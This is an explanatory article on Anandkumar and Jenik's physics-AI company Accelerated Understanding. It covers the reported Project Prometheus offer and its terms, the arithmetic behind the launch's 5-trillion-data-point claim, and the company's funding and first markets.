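# Accelerated Understanding, its founders and the offer from Bezos-backed Project Prometheus

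## The people, the two companies and the basic ideas

Accelerated Understanding Inc is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to predict physical processes, such as heat flow or weather, instead of text. Its founders are Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and her husband, the engineer Benedikt Jenik. In late 2024 the investor Vik Bajaj began talks with the couple that led to an offer to head Project Prometheus, an AI company for engineering and manufacturing backed by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. They carried on with their own company and launched it on 25 August 2026. By then Bezos and Bajaj were running Prometheus themselves and had raised $12 billion for it in a single round.

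The two companies have different views of how AI should deal with the physical world. Anandkumar and Jenik take the physics-first view, that AI should first learn to predict physical processes in general and then be applied to products. Prometheus takes the engineering-first view and builds its AI around designing and making products, with physics as one part of that work. It calls its goal the "artificial general engineer", an AI that can carry out engineering design in many fields.

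### Timeline

- Early 2024: Anandkumar and Jenik start their company, according to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026).
- Late 2024: Bajaj discusses a collaboration with the couple over dinner in greater Los Angeles, as Dastin, in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, reported for Reuters from records of the meeting.
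- November 2025: The New York Times reveals Prometheus to the public, and Fortune (2025) relays its report that Bezos is co-chief executive.
- 11 June 2026: Prometheus announces its Series B, the second large round of a young company's funding, worth $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. It has by now dropped "Project" from its name, as noted in Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026).
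- 25 August 2026: Accelerated Understanding launches with a model for physics.

The couple founded their company before they turned Bezos down, though readers could easily conclude the reverse from the Reuters headline. Dastin writes that the two "had already started their company" at the time of the dinner, when Bajaj was trying to recruit them. The early-2024 founding date rests on one newspaper profile, published after the launch, but it fits Anandkumar's employment history, since she left her last corporate job in 2023.

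Sources differ on when Prometheus started. Foresite Labs, Bajaj's former incubator, says in *Prometheus Raises $12 Billion at a $41 Billion Valuation* that it incubated the company with Arch Ventures in 2024. TIME's *Jeff Bezos* (2026) says Bezos co-founded it in late 2025. They could both be right. Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, an article on a small technology site, writes that Bezos put in seed money in late 2024 and began running the company later. If so, TIME's date is when he went from investor to executive. The Reuters account of the dinner at least shows that Bajaj was looking for scientific leaders a year before the public had heard of the company.

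### The four people

Anandkumar's job titles here come from her curriculum vitae, Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar*, because press accounts give them loosely. She has been Bren Professor in the university's department of computing and mathematical sciences since 2017, and she also worked in industry until 2023. She was principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, from 2016 to 2018. At the chip designer Nvidia, she was director of AI research from 2018 to 2022 and senior director until 2023. She has a first degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and a doctorate from Cornell, both in electrical engineering. She has not left academia for her company; the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Anima Anandkumar* still listed the Caltech chair as her post in May 2026.

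Anandkumar's scientific reputation rests largely on neural operators, the kind of network Accelerated Understanding builds on. Caltech's biography, *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*, credits her with inventing them, which is a little generous. The 2021 paper on the Fourier neural operator, the best-known version, has seven authors, with Zongyi Li first and Anandkumar last. Dastin's wording, that she "helped pioneer" the technology, is safer. She also had earlier ties to Amazon and Nvidia. While at Amazon, she attended small AI gatherings that Bezos hosted, and she says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, encouraged her to pursue the idea behind the company.

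Dastin describes Jenik as an AI infrastructure engineer, someone who builds and runs the computer clusters on which large models train. This skill matters more than usual here because the company's model takes in and produces more data than a single computer might hold.

Bajaj, the co-chief executive of Prometheus, is an investor, biotech entrepreneur and former executive at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. According to his Foresite Labs biography, *Vikram Bajaj, PhD*, he co-founded the health company Verily, a sister company of Google, and was its chief scientific officer. He later held the same post at GRAIL, which develops tests for early cancer detection. He also co-founded the drug company Xaira Therapeutics and is an adjunct associate professor at Stanford. The biography still lists him as chief executive of Foresite Labs, but this is out of date. BioCentury's *AI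 exec Reis-Filho leaves AstraZeneca for strategy role at Foresite Labs* (2026) shows that Jim Tananbaum held that job by August 2026.

Bezos shares that title. Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, calls it Bezos's first chief executive role since he handed over Amazon in 2021. Bezos is also one of the company's main funders, and was the largest backer of its first big round, the $6.2 billion Series A. Prometheus has no corporate ties to Amazon or Blue Origin, his rocket company, though Bezos told Axios that Blue Origin was a "case study" of the kind of customer he has in mind.

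### The basic ideas: heat in a chip

A computer chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and its busy parts get hotter than its idle ones. Heat becomes a bigger problem as manufacturers pack more transistors into less space. Anandkumar told Business Standard that her company is already working with chip makers on how to lay out chips so that physical effects don't cause problems. Suppose a designer wants to know how hot each part of a new chip will get.

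The physics of this is old and well understood. It takes the form of a partial differential equation, an equation saying how a quantity such as temperature changes across space and time. For the temperature *T* inside a uniform solid block, the equation is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial z^2}\right) + s$$

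The left-hand side is how fast the temperature at a point is rising. The bracket is positive when the point's immediate surroundings are warmer on average, so heat flows in, and negative when they are cooler. The number *α* measures how quickly the material evens out differences in temperature, and *s* is the heating from the transistors at that point. Nobody can write down a neat formula for *T* for a chip with a realistic layout, so engineers compute an approximation.

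To do so, they lay a grid over the chip and keep one temperature for each grid location. A solver, which is conventional software for such equations, then moves forward in small time steps. At each step it compares the temperature at each location with those of its six neighbours, uses the equation to calculate how much heat flows in or out, adds the heat from the transistors and stores the new temperature. Each stored number, the temperature at one location at one moment, is a data point.

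Fine grids require much more computation. A silicon chip 10 millimetres square and half a millimetre thick, with grid locations a tenth of a millimetre apart, has 50,000 locations. The simplest kind of solver breaks down if its time step is longer than the square of the spacing divided by 6*α*, which for silicon is about 19 microseconds here. Simulating one second therefore takes about 53,000 steps. Making the spacing ten times finer raises the number of locations a thousandfold, to 50 million, and makes the longest safe step a hundred times shorter, so the work grows by a factor of 100,000. Even this finer spacing, a hundredth of a millimetre, is far wider than a modern transistor.

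Engineers have ways to reduce the computation. Some solvers can take longer steps in exchange for more work at each one, and a grid can be fine near the hot spots and coarse elsewhere. The amount of computation is still a common complaint, and Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) raises it when introducing a study by Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that trains AI on physics. Designers also usually want to compare many layouts, and comparing a thousand means running the solver a thousand times.

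A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict the results of a solver or an experiment. To make one for the chip, a team might run the solver on several thousand layouts and save each layout with its calculated temperatures. The network predicts temperatures for these layouts, at first more or less at random, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to bring the predictions closer to the solver's results. After training, the network can predict temperatures for a new layout in one pass, or in a few long steps where the solver needs thousands of short ones.

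Before a learned simulator can give fast answers, someone has to do all the solver runs that train it, so it only makes sense for a question that will come up many times. It can also go badly wrong on a case unlike those in its training data, such as a chip with a new kind of cooling channel. Solvers make errors too, but an engineer can usually check and reduce them by refining the grid, and a neural network has no equivalent way to reduce its errors. Still, a good enough simulator could replace laboratory work as well as solver runs. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, argues that the time and cost of physical experiments hold science back more than any lack of ideas, and that AI will help most by making fewer experiments necessary.

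The simulator in this example handles only heat in chips. A foundation model is one large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. For example, a single model behind ChatGPT can draft a letter or write a computer program. An equivalent for physics would predict the temperatures in the chip, the airflow over a wing and the weather over the Atlantic. The Latent Space podcast titled an interview *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, after Anandkumar's complaint that no such model existed. One difficulty is a lack of data. Language models could learn from the web, whereas the podcast's hosts estimated that open data sets in many physical fields contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Prometheus faces a similar shortage. Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged to Axios that manufacturing has no equivalent of the internet as a source of data.

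The size of physical data is also a problem. Most language models are transformers, a network design that compares the pieces of its input with one another, which lets a model connect a pronoun with a name several sentences back. In text, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Context length is how much input a model handles at once, counted in tokens for text and in data points for physics. The standard design compares every piece with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. The leading models from Anthropic and Google take about a million tokens, according to Dastin's report. An input of that length requires about a trillion comparisons.

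The chip example exceeds that with a single snapshot, which holds 50 million temperatures on the finer grid. A thousand snapshots hold 50 billion. Anandkumar told Latent Space that industrial problems start at a few hundred grid points in each dimension, which she said meant a context length of hundreds of billions or even a trillion. A problem such as airflow can reach that range. A grid with 500 points in each of three directions, recorded at 500 moments, has 62.5 billion combinations of place and time. Storing five quantities for each (pressure, temperature and the three components of the wind) takes more than 300 billion values. She concluded that no transformer could handle this scale, even with all the world's computing power.

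That conclusion holds for a transformer that treats every data point as a separate piece and compares each piece with all the others. Designers often avoid this by grouping neighbouring points into patches, which shortens the input but can lose fine detail. They can also reduce the computation by comparing each piece with only some of the others. Accelerated Understanding chose to replace the transformer altogether with neural operators. These are networks that map one function to another (the layout of heat sources to the temperatures across the chip, for instance) and can therefore work on grids of different fineness.

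## The Prometheus offer and the founders' refusal

In late 2024, Bajaj was starting an AI company focused on the physical world, and Anandkumar's record with neural operators made her an obvious person to approach. Nearly all public information about his offer to her and Jenik comes from Dastin's Reuters article, published the day Accelerated Understanding launched.

### The dinner and the letter

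Reuters saw records of the first meeting and a copy of the offer letter, so the outline of the episode doesn't depend on anyone's memory. According to the records, Bajaj had dinner with the couple at an upscale restaurant in greater Los Angeles and discussed a collaboration. Anandkumar and Jenik already had a company, and Bajaj may have meant an investment in it, a merger or jobs for the two of them elsewhere.

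He later discussed an offer letter with them, entitled "Project Prometheus". Dastin gives no date for it. These are the terms he reports from the copy:

- Anandkumar could be the public face of the company, a member of its board and the owner of its scientific vision.
- Jenik could be a board observer.
- The two of them could get a 35% stake in the company.
- Their combined salary would be $1 million a year, doubling to $2 million after three months of work.
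- Investors including Bezos would provide more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing through Series B.

These terms were a proposal. Dastin consistently describes what the couple "could" receive, and he doesn't report that anyone signed the letter. Prometheus declined to comment.

The couple's side of the story has less support. Dastin interviewed both founders before the launch but quotes neither of them on the dinner, the letter or their decision. He names no source for his statement that they "ultimately kept building solo", and "walked away" appears only in the headline. A refusal is still the natural reading, since they had an offer and carried on without it. But the published facts would also fit an offer that Bajaj withdrew, or talks that ended before anyone gave a clear answer.

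Dastin doesn't say who showed Reuters the documents. An offer involving Bezos is good publicity for an unknown company, and the story came out on launch day. That's no reason to doubt that the letter exists, but the source may have chosen which documents to share.

It is also not entirely clear what job the couple were offered. Dastin opens by describing them as "once pitched to lead" Prometheus, but none of the roles he lists is chief executive. Anandkumar would have led the science and represented the company in public. Someone else, perhaps Bajaj, may have been meant to run the business.

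### What the terms offered in money and control

The salary is the easiest term to value. The couple would have earned a combined $1.75 million in their first year, with three months at a rate of $1 million a year and nine at $2 million. This is a lot for a start-up, where founders often pay themselves modestly and hope to get rich from their shares, but it was a small part of the offer.

The "committed rounds" would have mattered more to the work. A young company normally raises money one round at a time, negotiating each once it has something to show for the last. With both the Series A and the Series B promised in advance, the couple could have hired people and bought computing time without going back to investors every year or two. Investors often make later payments conditional on technical or commercial targets, but Dastin does not report whether this offer had such conditions, or what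 price the investors would have paid for their shares.

The price investors paid would have determined the couple's dilution, which is how far their percentage of the company fell when it sold new shares. If the $2 billion had bought half of the company at a single price, the company would have been worth $4 billion on paper. If the couple had 35% before the investors came in, they would have ended up with 17.5%, worth $700 million. If the letter guaranteed them 35% after all the rounds, their stake would have been worth $1.4 billion. Dastin's account is consistent with both readings. These sums are a better guide to the offer's value at the time than the company's later valuation.

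Two people who start a company own all of it until they sell or give away shares. At Prometheus, the couple would have begun with about a third. Bajaj's incubator, Foresite Labs, had been developing the project with Arch Ventures in 2024, and incubators usually take founding shares in return for their work. Bajaj would presumably have wanted his own stake too. The couple would have been joining a project he had already begun, even if the letter gave them prominent roles in it.

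A 35% stake is large, but it doesn't give its holders control. Shareholders normally elect directors by majority vote, so the owners of the other 65% could have outvoted the couple whenever they agreed. Each new funding round would have reduced the couple's share of the votes along with their stake. Some founders avoid this by holding shares with extra votes, but Dastin mentions no such arrangement.

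As a director, Anandkumar would have had a vote on the largest decisions, such as who should be chief executive and whether to buy another company. The weight of her vote would have depended on the size of the board, which Dastin doesn't report. As an observer, Jenik could have attended board meetings, read the papers and argued his views, but he would have had no vote. Directors can usually ask an observer to leave when they discuss confidential matters.

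The authority of an "owner of the scientific vision" would have depended on her contract, since company law defines no such position. The role could have been a strong one if the contract let her approve the research plan and its budget, but otherwise it would have carried little formal power. Being the public face would also have given her some informal leverage, because a company that has used a scientist's name to attract investors and staff has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with her. That leverage would have weakened once the company had other well-known people, and Bezos was already among the proposed investors.

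The reported terms were much more generous with money than with power. Anandkumar would have had great influence over the science as long as the other directors and owners agreed with her, but Dastin reported no term that would have let her overrule them.

### An illustration of the stake's later value

By June 2026 Prometheus was worth many times the value implied by the letter's $2 billion. The calculation below illustrates what the 35% might have become, using the published size of the later rounds and guesses at unpublished terms.

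Prometheus sold $12 billion of shares in its Series B at a valuation of $41 billion. *贝索斯AI公司Prometheus 完成120亿美元B轮融资，剑指“人工通用工程师”* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), calls this a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the new $12 billion. On that basis, the new shares made up 12/41 of the company, or 29.3%, and each existing shareholder's percentage stake fell to 29/41, or 70.7%, of what it had been.

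The Series A had diluted the earlier owners too, but by an unknown amount. If *d* is the fraction of the company that it sold, the value of the couple's stake after both rounds is

$$0.35 \times (1-d) \times \frac{29}{41} \times \$41\text{ billion} = 0.35 \times (1-d) \times \$29\text{ billion}$$

| Share of the company sold in the Series A | Couple's stake after the Series A | Couple's stake after the Series B | Value on paper |
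|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 28% | 19.8% | $8.1 billion |
| 40% | 21% | 14.9% | $6.1 billion |
| 60% | 14% | 9.9% | $4.1 billion |

A range of 20% to 40% is a reasonable guess for a large early round, but the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the sums Prometheus raised. If the $6.2 billion Series A bought only 20% of the company, the company was worth $31 billion afterwards. The Series B valued it at $29 billion before the new money, so the share price would have had to fall between the two rounds. That is possible but would be odd for a company about to raise another $12 billion. A sale of 40% implies a value of $15.5 billion after the Series A, which would have nearly doubled by June. The couple's stake would therefore probably have been worth less than the $8.1 billion in the first row, and the 60% case shows how much less it could have been.

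The valuation is also uncertain. TMTPost described the $41 billion as including the new money. If it didn't, the figures for the 20% and 40% cases rise to $11.5 billion and $8.6 billion.

The couple cannot be said to have lost any of these amounts by staying out. Start-ups usually make founders earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting. Under a common four-year schedule, a founder who started in January 2025 would have earned about 35% of the shares by June 2026. The couple's vested shares would have been worth $2.9 billion in the 20% case and $2.2 billion in the 40% case. If they had fallen out with the other owners and left, they might have kept only those shares.

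Prometheus also needs shares for its staff of about 150, since technology companies commonly set some aside to recruit and keep employees. If it issued new shares for this purpose and they made up a tenth of the company, every figure in the table would fall by a tenth.

Even the shares they had earned might not have been worth their paper value. A headline valuation applies the price investors paid for the newest shares to all the others. But investors in large rounds usually get preferred shares, which let them take their money back first if the company is sold. The two rounds raised $18.2 billion in total, so on the usual terms, a sale of Prometheus for $18 billion would leave nothing for the ordinary shares that founders hold. The couple would also have had trouble selling their shares. GeekWire (2026) quotes Bezos telling CNBC it was "too early to think about" listing Prometheus on the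 stock market.

The greatest difficulty in estimating the couple's loss is that Prometheus became a $41 billion company without them. The letter projected that it would raise a little over $2 billion through the Series B, and it actually raised about nine times as much. Investors were backing a business that Bezos ran. By his own account in GeekWire, he started in late 2024 as a founding investor alongside Bajaj and took a larger part only after being impressed by the company's progress. With Anandkumar as its public face, he might have remained an investor, and outsiders might have put in far less. The company might also have followed her approach to physics, and nobody can say whether that would have made it more valuable. Any estimate would also have to subtract the value of the shares the couple kept in Accelerated Understanding.

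### Possible reasons for the refusal

Dastin doesn't say why the couple refused or when the talks ended, so any explanation is a guess. The two sides may have disagreed over whether to spend the company's money on buying factories or on training models.

Such a dispute is plausible. Hoffman reported in June 2026 that Bezos and Bajaj had been raising money to buy industrial companies or build competitors to them, though the two men wouldn't discuss it with her. On the same day, Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus might buy parts of companies that could benefit from its technology, according to GeekWire. Axios wrote that one purpose of the reported plan was to get data from those companies for Prometheus's AI.

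Anandkumar and Jenik have less need for factories because they expect to get much of their data elsewhere. They discussed their methods in an interview with Latent Space after the launch. *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, Summify's machine-made summary of the interview, reports that the company produces training data with solvers and also checks its model's predictions directly against the equations of physics. Founders who believe this will work have little reason to spend billions of dollars on factories for data. The couple may well have wanted to spend the money on computing instead.

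But nothing in Dastin's article shows that the two sides ever argued about this. Hoffman and Axios were writing about a year and a half after the dinner, and the plan to buy companies may not have existed when Bajaj was talking to the couple. Prometheus has also been doing both, training AI while its founders look for companies to buy, so a quarrel would more likely have been about how to divide the money or which to do first. The two sides had enough in common for Bajaj to make an offer, and Dastin introduces the episode by writing that "a similar idea" had interested Bezos.

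Bezos, whose role as co-chief executive of Project Prometheus became public in November 2025, said he took the job because he saw the company's potential and "couldn't sit on the sidelines", according to GeekWire's report of his CNBC interview. He would not have been filling the post Anandkumar refused, since the letter described a scientific role.

Anandkumar has talked a good deal about her aims since the launch, but apparently not about this decision. Prometheus doesn't appear in Latent Space's notes on its August interview with her or in Summify's summary of the joint interview. She or Jenik may have made a passing remark that was left out, but a considered explanation would probably have been included.

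Anandkumar's published views show what she might have given up. In her 2026 essay, she calls for AI models that can simulate physics in fine detail "at all scales", and she told Dastin that putting physics at the centre of intelligence was "a nature-centric view". A company organised around designing and manufacturing products might have been reluctant to pursue such a general project. But she wrote the essay and spoke to Dastin after the talks with Bajaj, and she was not explaining why the talks failed in either case.

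The terms of the letter suggest more ordinary motives. The couple already had their own company, and at Prometheus they would have had a minority stake and one board vote between them. The promised capital was the strongest reason to accept, but they later found computing companies that would supply hardware without it. They could have turned Bajaj down to stay independent even if they had agreed with him about factories.

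## The August 2026 launch, the five-trillion claim and the company's funding

Accelerated Understanding launched on 25 August 2026, after operating without publicity for about two and a half years. Anandkumar and Jenik presented an AI model for physics and said that in tests it had handled 5 trillion data points in a single query. They said much less about the model's accuracy or who had funded it.

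### What the founders announced

The founders are selling one model for many uses. Dastin lists chip design, robotics, extreme weather forecasting and the analysis of geological data for energy companies. Businesses usually need a different mathematical model for each, but Anandkumar told him that a single AI could answer all their physics questions. She and Jenik said they would start with business customers rather than a consumer product.

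In their joint interview with Latent Space, they said they had trained the model with up to a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and on inputs of up to a trillion data points, according to Summify's machine-made summary. Such summaries can get numbers wrong, but this one agrees with Dastin's article on the 5 trillion.

A trillion parameters is a lot even for a language model. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model from 2025, has about that many. But parameter counts are hard to compare across designs. The standard Fourier neural operator keeps separate parameters for each wave pattern it tracks in the data, so doubling the number of patterns along each of four dimensions multiplies these parameters by 16. If Accelerated Understanding's network works similarly, it could have reached a trillion parameters without being as versatile as a language model of that size.

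Coverage of the company between August and October 2026 mentions no technical paper, benchmark result or error figure for the model, and no way for the public to try it. A paper would normally explain which equations the model was trained on and how the founders ran their largest test. A benchmark, a standard set of test problems, would let outsiders compare the model with other learned simulators. Error figures would show how much its predictions differ from a solver's results or measurements.

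The founders may have given customers this information privately, and companies often withhold technical details for commercial reasons. But outsiders have less information here than they had about some of Anandkumar's earlier work. Latent Space describes how she set out to build an open-source AI weather model, which anyone could download and compare with the real weather.

### The arithmetic of 5 trillion data points

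Neither Dastin nor Summify gives the shape of the grid in the largest test. Several plausible grids would produce the same total:

| Grid locations | Moments | Quantities stored | Data points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 73 | 1 | 5.0 trillion |
| 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 15 | 5 | 5.2 trillion |
| 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 trillion |
| 10,000 × 10,000 × 500 | 100 | 1 | 5.0 trillion |

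In the first row, a cube with 4,096 points on each side has 68.7 billion points in total. Storing one quantity, such as temperature, at each point for 73 moments gives about 5.0 trillion values. Storing five quantities would reach the same total in about 15 moments.

These totals grow quickly because a simulation has three dimensions of space and one of time. The airflow example in the first section, with 500 points in each direction and 500 moments, came to a little over 300 billion values. Doubling the resolution in all four dimensions multiplies that total by 16, giving the 5 trillion in the third row. An engineer could then see details half as large, which is useful but sounds less impressive than a sixteenfold increase in data.

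The last row covers the chip from the heat example, which is 10 millimetres square and half a millimetre thick, with grid locations a thousandth of a millimetre apart. Five trillion data points are enough for a hundred snapshots of its temperature. With locations a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart, which is wider than the spacing of the most modern transistors, a single snapshot would need 50 trillion. A chip designer using this model would therefore have to simulate the whole chip on a coarser grid, or only a small part of it in full detail.

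#### Memory

Neural networks often store a number in two bytes, and 5 trillion such numbers take up 10 terabytes. The Well, Polymathic AI's collection of physics simulations for training neural networks, totals 15 terabytes, according to the Simons Foundation. A single query of this size would therefore hold two-thirds as much data as the collection.

Large neural networks run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. A large accelerator might have 192 gigabytes of memory, so holding the query alone would take 53 of them. Using four bytes per number, as many scientific programs do, would raise that to 105.

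The network also needs memory for its intermediate results, because each layer typically turns every data point into a longer list of numbers. If each list had 32 entries, the results for one layer would fill about 320 terabytes, the memory of nearly 1,700 accelerators. Engineers can use fewer by processing the data in portions, but this takes longer. Dastin doesn't report how many accelerators the company used, but the test must have needed a cluster of computers.

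The founders' description of their training fits this arithmetic. According to Summify, they said some samples were too large for an accelerator or even a whole node (one computer in a cluster). A typical node has eight accelerators, which at 192 gigabytes each have about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. A sample of a trillion two-byte numbers takes up 2 terabytes.

The company therefore had to build new software for sharding, which means splitting data or a model across many computers. Suppose each computer takes one block of the chip. To work out how the temperature changes at the edge of its block, it needs the temperatures just across the border, so neighbouring computers have to exchange data. Some operations, including the main one in a Fourier neural operator, use the whole grid at once, so every computer may need data from all the others. A badly designed system can spend more time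 moving data between computers than calculating.

If the software works at 5 trillion data points, it is a serious piece of engineering, and Jenik's experience with large clusters was probably important to it. But running at that scale is not evidence that the model's predictions are right, because an untrained network with random parameters could process the same grid on the same computers and produce nonsense.

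The largest query was also five times the size of the largest training input the founders mentioned. A neural operator can accept a finer grid than it was trained on, but its predictions may get worse as the grid differs more from the training data. Without error figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much worse.

#### Time and cost

The published accounts don't say how long the query took to run, so outsiders can't tell whether it was quicker or cheaper than a solver. If each accelerator rented for $5 an hour, 53 would cost $265 an hour and 1,700 would cost $8,500. A large chip maker could easily afford either for an important question. Comparing a thousand layouts at an hour each would cost $265,000 with the smaller cluster and $8.5 million with the larger one.

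Most customers would rarely need such large queries. According to Summify, the founders said that coarser grids are good enough for a first look at a design and that they reserve the full 5 trillion for the hardest problems. An engineer might use a coarse grid to cut a thousand layouts down to ten, then study those ten in detail. For this kind of work, the accuracy and price of ordinary queries matter more than the size of the largest one.

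### Comparisons with language models and supercomputers

Dastin compares the 5 trillion data points with the roughly one million tokens that leading language models can take. The physics model handles 5 million times as many, which he likens to reading *War and Peace* 5 million times in one sitting. His arithmetic is correct, but tokens and data points are very different.

A weather map with a point at every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude has 1,440 × 720 points, or slightly more than a million. By Dastin's measure, one such map of surface temperature is about as long as *War and Peace*. But a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract, while a temperature on a fine grid is usually close to the temperatures around it, so a reader could often guess it if it were missing.

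Data points are not always easy to guess. In turbulent air, small eddies can affect the larger flow, so averaging them away can spoil a prediction. A model that takes in the full grid has an advantage in such cases, but the size of the advantage depends on the problem, and counting data points is a poor way to measure it.

The number of dimensions also makes the comparison look more dramatic than it is. Text is a single sequence, whereas the physical data has four dimensions. A million data points make a grid with about 32 points in each dimension, and 5 trillion make one with about 1,500. The larger grid has 5 million times as many points but is only about 47 times finer in each dimension. For many engineering problems, that would still be enough to turn a useless simulation into a useful one.

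A designer can also change the number of pieces by dividing the data differently. A transformer that treated every data point as a separate piece would need 25 trillion times as many comparisons as it does for a million tokens, which is impractical. If the designer instead groups the data into patches with 32 points in each dimension, each patch contains about a million data points. The whole query then has only 4.8 million patches, about five times as many pieces as a million-token prompt.

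Patches that large could lose a lot of fine detail. According to Summify, the founders' model takes in the raw data without compressing it. Doing this without losing accuracy elsewhere would be a better argument for their design than the comparison with *War and Peace*.

A language model can work on a physics problem without reading the grid, by writing the input files for a solver, running it and reading a short table of results. Dastin notes that companies already use AI that writes programs and reasons through text for semiconductor work. A chip maker choosing between such a system and Accelerated Understanding's model would want to know which gives better designs for the money, and could learn little about that from the length of the prompt.

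Simulations run with conventional physics software are a more useful comparison for the size of the test. P. K. Yeung's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has simulated turbulence on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, using a grid with 32,768 points on each side. The grid has about 35 trillion points, seven times the number of data points in Accelerated Understanding's test. Each point has three velocity components, so a single snapshot contains more than 100 trillion values.

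The solver also calculates a new snapshot at every time step, while the 5 trillion data points may be the total across many snapshots. Five trillion is therefore well short of the largest physical simulations. It may be a record for a neural network, though nobody keeps an official list.

The Frontier simulation needed one of the world's most powerful computers. A learned simulator that gave similar results on a few hundred accelerators would be a major advance, even if its grid were smaller. To show that its model can do this, the company would have to run the model and a solver on the same problem and publish the errors, running times and hardware for each. It would also have to count the computing used for training, spread over the number of queries customers are likely to make.

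### Funding and hardware

Anandkumar declined to discuss funding with Dastin. She told him that the company had partnerships with computing providers, which had supplied clusters for developing and running its AI, but she wouldn't name them. No funding round, valuation or investor had become public by early December 2026. American start-ups don't have to announce their rounds in the press, so the company may have raised money without announcing it.

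The word "partnership" could describe several arrangements, with different consequences for the founders. The providers may have rented them the clusters at a discount or given them free computing time in the hope of winning a large customer later. Neither would reduce the couple's ownership. The company may instead have paid with shares, which would make the providers investors and dilute the founders' stakes somewhat, as an ordinary funding round would.

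The hardware was probably worth a lot. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because they store several other numbers along with it. A trillion parameters would therefore need 16 terabytes, which would fill 84 accelerators of the same size before the company loaded any physical data. It would have needed many more to finish training in a reasonable time. For example, a thousand accelerators at $5 an hour each would cost about $3.7 million a month.

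An ordinary venture-capital round could cover several months of that, but few founders could pay it themselves. Free or cheap hardware would therefore have let Anandkumar and Jenik put off raising money, or raise less and keep more of the company. It would also have made them dependent on the providers, who might charge more once the first agreement ended. Summify's summary reports that the founders intend to keep scaling up, but nothing published shows how long the agreements last or whether they cover a larger model.

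Nvidia is an obvious possible backer because it often invests in AI companies that use its chips, and Anandkumar worked there for five years. Dastin asked Nvidia whether it was backing the company but got no reply, which isn't evidence either way.

Dastin reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took an early interest in the science. Anandkumar led a team that worked on new uses of Nvidia's chips in advanced AI. One of its early projects showed that AI could speed up weather prediction while matching the accuracy of the forecasters' own computations. Huang presented her work on neural operators at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, in 2021.

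Anandkumar credits Huang with encouraging the idea behind her company. She recalled telling him that AI could eat the lunch of theoretical physicists, and said he replied, "I want it to eat all their lunches." The conference presentation was public, but she is the only source for their conversations.

None of this means Huang has endorsed the model she launched in 2026. He was praising research she did as his employee, more than two years before she and Jenik founded the company. He also had a good reason to encourage her even if he never meant to invest, because Nvidia would benefit from more AI in physics, much of which would run on its chips.

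### The first markets

The company is starting with semiconductors and energy, according to Summify's summary of the joint interview. The founders also mentioned aerospace, but as one of the fields they had chosen for training the model.

In October 2026, Anandkumar told Business Standard that the company was already working with chip makers, but she declined to name them and didn't say whether they were paying. A large manufacturer may test a new tool for months before it signs a contract, so her statement is good evidence that the company has found firms willing to try its model, but not that it has much revenue.

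Semiconductors suit a learned simulator because designers have many similar layouts to compare. Test chips are also slow and expensive to build, so a good prediction is valuable. Chip makers can check the model against their own solvers and measurements before relying on it.

The founders want to help with both chip design and manufacture. For design, Summify mentions designing digital and analogue circuits together. A digital circuit treats a voltage as either a zero or a one, so it can tolerate small disturbances. An analogue circuit, such as the one that receives a phone's radio signal, uses the exact voltage and is more sensitive to heat or interference from nearby circuits. Engineers often design the two kinds separately and leave a safety margin between them. With a reliable simulation of the whole chip, they might be able to put the circuits closer together or run them faster.

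Manufacturing limits such improvements. A chip factory gives designers a process design kit, a set of files describing the components it can make and the rules a layout must follow. These kits came up in the founders' interview, according to Summify. A design that looks better in the simulation is worthless if the factory can't make it, so the company will need its customers' rules and probably some of their confidential data. That may be one reason Anandkumar wouldn't name the customers.

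The energy work consists of designing equipment and searching underground for resources such as geothermal energy or critical minerals. Equipment design resembles the chip problem. An engineer proposes a shape, the model predicts how heat or fluid will move through it, and the engineer tries to improve the shape.

The search starts from measurements and works backwards. A geothermal company might measure how vibrations travel through the ground to find hot rock with water flowing through it. It can guess an arrangement of rocks, simulate the measurements it would produce and compare them with the real ones. It then adjusts the guess and tries again, perhaps thousands of times. A learned simulator could make each attempt much faster.

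Even with a fast simulator, the main difficulty is that quite different arrangements of rock can produce nearly the same measurements. The company would have to find many possible arrangements and estimate how likely each one is, and an error in the simulator could lead it to drill in the wrong place. The results are also harder to check than they are for chips, because a geothermal well costs millions of dollars and tests only one location.

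Business Standard also reports that weather agencies have embraced Anandkumar's AI model, and describes a medical catheter that her team designed by simulating different shapes before making one. These are real applications of her research, but the weather models go back to her time at Nvidia, and the catheter came from her work at Caltech. Neither is a test of the general model that she and Jenik launched in August, and the company has not yet named a customer for that model.

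## The physics-first case: one neural-operator model for many kinds of physics

Anandkumar and Jenik's case for the physics-first view appears mostly in her 2026 essay, and their interviews supply the rest. The argument has three premises:

1. Scientists and engineers have plenty of ideas, and the time and cost of testing them in experiments hold progress back.
2. An accurate simulation can replace many of these experiments and show how to improve a design.
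3. Different kinds of physics have so much in common that a model can get better at each by learning several.

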